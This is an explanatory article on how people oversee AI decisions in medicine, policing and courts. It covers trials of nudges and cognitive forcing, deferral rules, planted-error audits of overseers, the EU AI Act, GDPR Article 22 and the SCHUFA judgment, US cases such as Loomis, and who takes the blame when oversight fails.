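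### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The earlier trial in Pakistan showed that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of AI training. In the 2026 follow-up, Qazi and colleagues tested a nudge, a small change in how the screen presents advice that leaves the physician free to ignore it. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

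At the top of the panel, the nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below that, it used a numeric rating and a coloured light to show how much confidence to place in the recommendation for that case.

According to the trial's registry entry, Qazi and colleagues planned to set the light by averaging three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. Suppose ChatGPT is usually right 90% of the time and the three models give ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%. The average is 85%, so the light is red. The researchers chose to use three models to reduce the effect of any one model's poor calibration.

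Blinded reviewers scored the answers much as in the earlier trial, and physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, the average improvement on those would be about 15 points. But the overall result doesn't show whether the physicians caught more errors or made better use of the sound advice, and it doesn't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts.

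The result is encouraging because the nudge requires very little effort from the physician. But the nudge may work less well in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors. A model may detect a planted error that it wouldn't have made itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the same model may rate the recommendation highly, and the other two models may make the same error. The light could then turn orange or even green beside wrong advice. A trial using ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder test.

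### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing, in which people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It also tested two milder versions, one that made participants wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them request it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

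When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who only saw its suggestion and an explanation. The forcing groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, the two groups with AI were almost equally accurate, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Forcing must therefore have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, by about 5 percentage points on these figures. It would be worthwhile where following the AI's bad advice does more harm than ignoring its good advice.

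Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy demanding thinking, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could have been due to chance. In the heart-sound trial, clinicians did not benefit from committing first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a related process for a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess a case separately, and the AI then synthesizes the two assessments. This preserves the clinician's independent view, but she has to work through every case in full, so the AI saves her little time.

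### What training can and can't do

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to announce, but the evidence for it is thin. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the trained physicians in the earlier trial in Pakistan consulted ChatGPT. If the 14-point loss came entirely from those who did, they lost about 20 points on average because of flawed advice.

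Teaching people only that AI can be wrong may not help, because they can't easily tell when it has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues found that AI improved the accuracy of 65 medical students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy hadn't changed did, so they noticed that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them. Hayden and colleagues recommend that students practise on cases with AI and then discuss the results with teachers, but they did not test this.

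Having overseers practise on the tool's past errors, then showing them the right answers, seems more promising than a lecture because it would teach them where that particular system fails. The hospital would first have to collect those errors, then update the course whenever the developer changes the model. Training that simply encourages suspicion could do harm among doctors like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who already rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

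### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

The measures so far leave the person to decide when to trust the AI. Under deferral, a rule makes that choice by assigning each case to either the AI or a person. For each case, the rule estimates how likely the AI and the person are to make each kind of error, multiplies those probabilities by the harm each error would do, and adds up the results for each of them. The case goes to whichever has the lower expected harm. If there are too few staff, they first get the cases in which a person would reduce expected harm the most.

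Suppose three head scans arrive, and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm while a missed bleed does 20.

| Scan | AI's chance of a miss / false alarm | AI's expected cost | Radiologist's chance of a miss / false alarm | Radiologist's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear image | 0.1% / 1% | 0.03 | 0.2% / 2% | 0.06 |
| B: faint shadow | 5% / 10% | 1.10 | 2% / 10% | 0.50 |
| C: recent brain surgery | 2% / 40% | 0.80 | 1% / 10% | 0.30 |

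The AI should decide scan A, and the radiologist should read B and C. If she has time for only one, she should read B, because that lowers the expected loss by 0.60, compared with 0.50 for C. The AI is much more likely to be wrong about C, but its likely mistake there is a false alarm. A fuller calculation would also account for her time.

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) at Google described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It learns from past cases in which the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis are known. It identifies the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI, and defers to clinicians when a new case has one of those scores.

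On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers at the same rate of missed cancers, and it cut clinicians' work by 66%. It also reduced false positives in tuberculosis screening for three of five commercial AI systems. Both results come from calculations on old cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases passed to them. Clinicians might tire faster if every scan were hard, or stay more alert because more scans showed disease.

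The MASAI trial later tested a simpler form of routing on real patients, using the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Its success supports routing in general more than it supports CoDoC's rule, because MASAI did not estimate the radiologists' errors or let the AI decide alone.

Deferral fails when the AI assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that makes bleeds look different, and the rule still estimates a 0.1% chance of a missed bleed when the actual chance is 30%. The rule then calculates an expected loss of 0.02 from missed bleeds on such a scan, when the correct figure is 6. It sends radiologists only the cases it classifies as difficult, so none of them will see the scan.

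A hospital can have people check a random sample of the AI's cases, but this protects few patients directly. If the AI reads 10,000 scans on its own and gets 50 wrong, a random 5% sample will include only about two or three of those errors. Sampling is mainly useful for finding faults that affect many scans.

### Checking the overseer

An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. A hospital could similarly show a radiologist an occasional wrong AI result, as long as the system reveals the test before her report reaches a patient.

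Planted errors can also improve the overseer's performance by making errors less rare and giving her feedback. They may make her more suspicious of correct results, so the hospital also needs to measure how often she overrides those. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's real ones, her measured catch rate will be higher than her catch rate for real errors.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans a month, 10 of which contain a planted error. After five months, she has caught 30 of the 50 errors. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a check that hardly works, but not to rank competent radiologists. A department with 20 radiologists would have 1,000 planted errors by then, and could estimate its overall catch rate to within about three percentage points.

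Car makers cannot test drivers by putting a pedestrian in front of a car on a public road, so they monitor drivers' attention instead. Attention is a weaker measure of whether a driver would catch an error.

Audits of real decisions have a different weakness if they cover only overrides. The earlier overseer handles 1,000 cases, catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors and wrongly overrides 18 of its 900 correct answers. An audit of her 58 overrides would find that 69% were right, which looks good, but it would miss the 60 errors she accepted in the other 942 cases. A random sample of 100 of those cases would contain about six errors, so auditors need to examine agreements as well as overrides.

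The auditor should judge each case before seeing what the AI and the overseer decided, because their decisions may influence her too. Software can help by recording diagnoses and flagging possible mistakes, as in the hospital example from Gaube and colleagues.

A workload limit protects the time available for each check. It works only if the organisation decides in advance what happens to cases above the limit, because otherwise staff will be under pressure to ignore it. When time is short, overseers may do better to concentrate on particular cases. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants found it more satisfying to look for the AI's known weaknesses or review borderline answers than to check everything. Checking selectively leaves the other cases unchecked, and the organisation should say so openly.

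### Removing a check that doesn't work

If none of these measures gives a person a real chance of catching errors, an organisation can stop relying on that person. It could, for example, restrict the AI to uses in which its mistakes do little harm or someone can verify its output. Detroit did this when it limited facial recognition searches to serious crimes and required independent evidence before an arrest. The organisation then gives up some of the tool's benefits.

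The other option is to test whether the AI is good enough to act alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the images. If the photographs aren't good enough, it prompts staff to retake them.

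*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the system on 900 patients at 10 sites. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 of them and unnecessarily refer about 84 of the other 900 to a specialist.

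Those numbers are acceptable partly because many people with diabetes would otherwise get no eye examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye examination at their clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% in the second.

Retinopathy screening also suits a system that acts alone. A specialist examines the patients it refers, so people still catch its false alarms. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so another screening a year later can find what the system missed. The developer and the clinics still have to watch for faults that affect many patients, such as errors caused by a new camera that produces different images. A missed brain bleed, however, can kill within hours, so software that cleared head scans without human review would need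 to miss far fewer cases than one in eight.

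## What does the law require of the overseer, and who answers when oversight fails?

An organisation can't always remove overseers it finds ineffective, because the law may require a person to take part in the decision. These laws mostly place duties on the companies that build or use the AI, and rarely specify how many errors the person must catch. But a doctor or driver who misses an error may have to answer for it personally.

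### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for "high-risk" AI between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or police force that uses it. High-risk systems include the AI in many medical devices and many of the AI tools that police and courts use.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

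According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, because competence and training give the overseer knowledge, and authority gives them power. But neither article mentions time or workload. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough staff and time for each case, but a hospital could interpret it as a telephone helpline.

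The AI Act's duty to make people aware of automation bias is weaker than it looks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions how anyone could enforce it, and argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that awareness may not help much.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition searches. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police where the rule would be disproportionate. If two officers each wrongly accepted 14% of false matches, as the Sydney passport officers did, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about 2%. But a close lookalike is likely to fool both of them.

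Article 26 has another safeguard, which police can't avoid in this way. They may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone solely on the output of a search through recorded images. Detroit's rule is similar but specifies more precisely what other evidence officers need.

### Duties that do not apply yet

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them a few days before the deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

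This timetable largely doesn't apply to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes new vehicle approval rules. The driver monitoring rules described earlier therefore matter more to drivers than Article 14 does.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The stricter wording about overseers is still in the amended Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. A hospital therefore has a stricter duty to ensure AI knowledge in the radiologist it appoints to check the system than in its staff generally.

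In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers partly blamed the delay on late technical standards, which are supposed to tell providers how to comply. Johann Laux illustrated the stakes in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast with the example of an employer who gives an overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to confirm that she has been instructed. Somebody would have to test what she does with the instructions to know whether they work.

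*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same choice, between simple checklists and expensive experiments. A hospital that trains its radiologists, records their attendance and gives them authority to override the AI would pass a checklist. But if it then planted wrong results and the radiologists caught only 20% of them, most people would say the oversight had failed. The Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a catch rate, so a regulator would have to decide whether 20% breaks the law. Laux acknowledges that testing is slow and costly, and businesses may not want to wait for it.

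### When a score counts as the decision

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (Article 22). An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It was the court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

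SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

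The CJEU rejected this division of labour. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The processing was solely automated because a computer had produced the score by itself. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the decision.

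Otherwise, the court reasoned, people might be unable to get an explanation of their score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment still allows a company to use such scores if a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

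The SCHUFA judgment means that a doctor's signature may not be enough to keep a hospital AI's output outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Much would depend on how often doctors depart from that output. In the MASAI trial, radiologists chose not to recall most of the women with an extra-high-risk flag, so the flag didn't determine the outcome. When police and criminal courts deal with crime, they generally come under a separate directive instead of the GDPR. The directive has a similar restriction, which the judgment did not interpret.

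The EDPS recommends a similar approach, though it says it isn't interpreting the law. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and provide effective oversight accordingly.

The court's test can show how much influence a score has, but not whether the person reviewing it does so well. A hospital could fall under Article 22 if its doctors agree with an excellent system 99% of the time, but might not if they often reject the system's correct answers.

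Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that critics said would weaken the article. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped that proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament had to wait until Parliament agreed on its own position.

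### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

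This wording directly addresses decisions that a person signs without really reviewing them. An insurer's doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial, the average for doctors using Cigna's PxDx, would struggle to show that her involvement was meaningful. But the Act does not specify how much time, information or authority a person needs. It lets the government define in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

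The UK has also made it easier for organisations to use fully automated decisions. They can now generally do so without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a hospital gains less freedom than a lender does. For many other decisions, the human will review only the cases that people challenge, instead of approving each one.

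### Three American approaches

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 or Article 22. Courts, a federal regulator and state legislatures have each dealt with particular uses.

**Risk scores at sentencing.** In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his Wisconsin sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't check how COMPAS had calculated his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain what other factors support the sentence.

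The court required every report containing a COMPAS score to include a written warning to judges. The warning must say, for example, that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stands, but it binds only Wisconsin's courts.

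The warning gives a judge reasons to distrust COMPAS in general but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. A defendant cannot easily prove that a score influenced his sentence if the judge also cites his record and the seriousness of the offence. The judge herself may not know that the score influenced her if it worked as an anchor.

**Advice to doctors.** Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies this test, relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

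The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a tool that reads mammograms or head scans is a device however well its results are explained. The FDA has also taken the position that software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

That is a sensible use of the evidence on time pressure, but the test concerns what a clinician could review, not what she will notice. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) describes three things a doctor has to confirm about a language model's answer: that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the answer interprets them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The last two checks can take as long as working out the answer independently. The model also generates its own explanation,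 which may not describe how it reached the answer.

**Insurance denials.** California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

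Doctors who signed denials in batches without opening a file would struggle to comply with either law. But neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, so a doctor who opens every file for a few seconds might appear to comply. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, as many large American employers do.

### Should an agency have to prove that oversight works?

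Most of these rules assume that a person with the right training or authority will make the AI safer. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that people generally can't do what any of these policies expect.

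His second argument is that such policies can do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. In *Loomis*, the court would have found it much harder to approve a secret score that nobody had validated locally if judges had no discretion over its use. If judges can't correct for the score's faults, their discretion has made the tool easier to adopt without making it safer. Both sides can then deflect blame, the vendor by saying that a judge made the decision and the judge by saying that she relied on an approved tool.

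Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval.

The evidence from courts and clinics supports much of Green's argument, but MASAI shows that oversight can work and that researchers can test it before a programme adopts it everywhere. Green's proposal would favour arrangements tested in this way over those that are only assumed to work.

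A strict version could also delay a tool that would reduce errors even with a mediocre overseer, leaving patients or defendants exposed to those errors while an agency proves that the overseer is good. Laboratory evidence may not apply to a busy court, so an agency may need to use the tool to test it. A limited trial with random assignment, like the one in Dane County, would be a reasonable way to do this.

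One reply to Green is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) accept that people often oversee AI poorly, but note that oversight can still promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses treatment may know something missing from her file.

This is a good reason to give people a hearing, but not all human involvement counts as one. The person affected must have a real chance to be heard, which defendants in the mid-Atlantic city rarely got. A right to contest a decision may also help only a few people. Cigna, for example, expected few patients to appeal PxDx denials. An agency that provides a fair hearing still has to find out whether its tool works.

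Laux offers a different reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He accepts that overseers are fallible but thinks institutions can plan for this, much as democracies plan for fallible politicians by limiting their terms, dividing their powers and letting courts review what they do.

Laux derives six principles from this comparison: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before the courts, and transparency. A hospital could apply them by requiring reasons for overrides, rotating reviewers, having two people decide the hardest cases, and publishing how often reviewers miss errors. The group discussions before a recall in PRAIM are already a form of collective decision-making.

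The two positions are closer than they seem. Laux's principles suggest how to design oversight, and meeting Green's burden of proof would show whether the design works. The principles need testing because extra reviewers can fail together, as they did in the Williams case. Laux said in the podcast that, ideally, researchers would evaluate every oversight policy before anyone trusted it.

### Who takes the blame

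In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame despite having had limited control. She drew partly on aviation accidents, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with confusing information. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had shaped the situation, partly by reducing their practice at flying by hand.

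Laux gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a later example, because people first blamed the pilots, before learning that an automated system had kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In the Benavides civil case, a jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. Civil courts can divide blame between a person and a company more easily than a criminal prosecution of one individual can.

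Medicine is a harder test because doctors have more control than a pilot in a sudden emergency. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents American medical licensing boards, said that the doctor is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo reports that it also said doctors should be held accountable for any harm. The federation acknowledged that doctors may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expected them to interpret the output and justify what they did.

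This position is reasonable because doctors are licensed to make judgements that patients can't make for themselves. A doctor can also usually examine the patient, order another test or ignore the software. If she could blame the AI whenever she followed it, she would have less reason to check. If she asks a chatbot for a diagnosis on her own initiative and acts on the answer without examining the patient, she isn't a moral crumple zone, because she had control and failed to use it.

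The case is different if a hospital buys a sepsis tool, never tests it on its own patients, sets the alert threshold badly and gives a doctor one minute to respond to each alert. The doctor may have no way of knowing that the tool misses most cases. Holding her responsible for "any harms" would closely fit Elish's description, because the people who chose the tool and the staffing levels had more control than she did.

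Doctors may also be poor at the task the boards assign them. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated cases, and senior doctors may do better. But making clinicians liable for errors they seldom notice will more often lead to compensation or punishment after harm than prevent it.

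State boards, rather than the federation, decide whether to discipline a doctor, and courts decide whether she has to pay compensation. In an American negligence case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care, not merely that an AI error caused harm. The patient may also be able to sue the hospital or the developer.

European law is shifting some of the risk to manufacturers. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. They will still have to show that the software was defective, though courts can presume this where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A doctor who missed the software's error could still face a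 separate claim, but the manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by arguing that the doctor was supposed to catch it.
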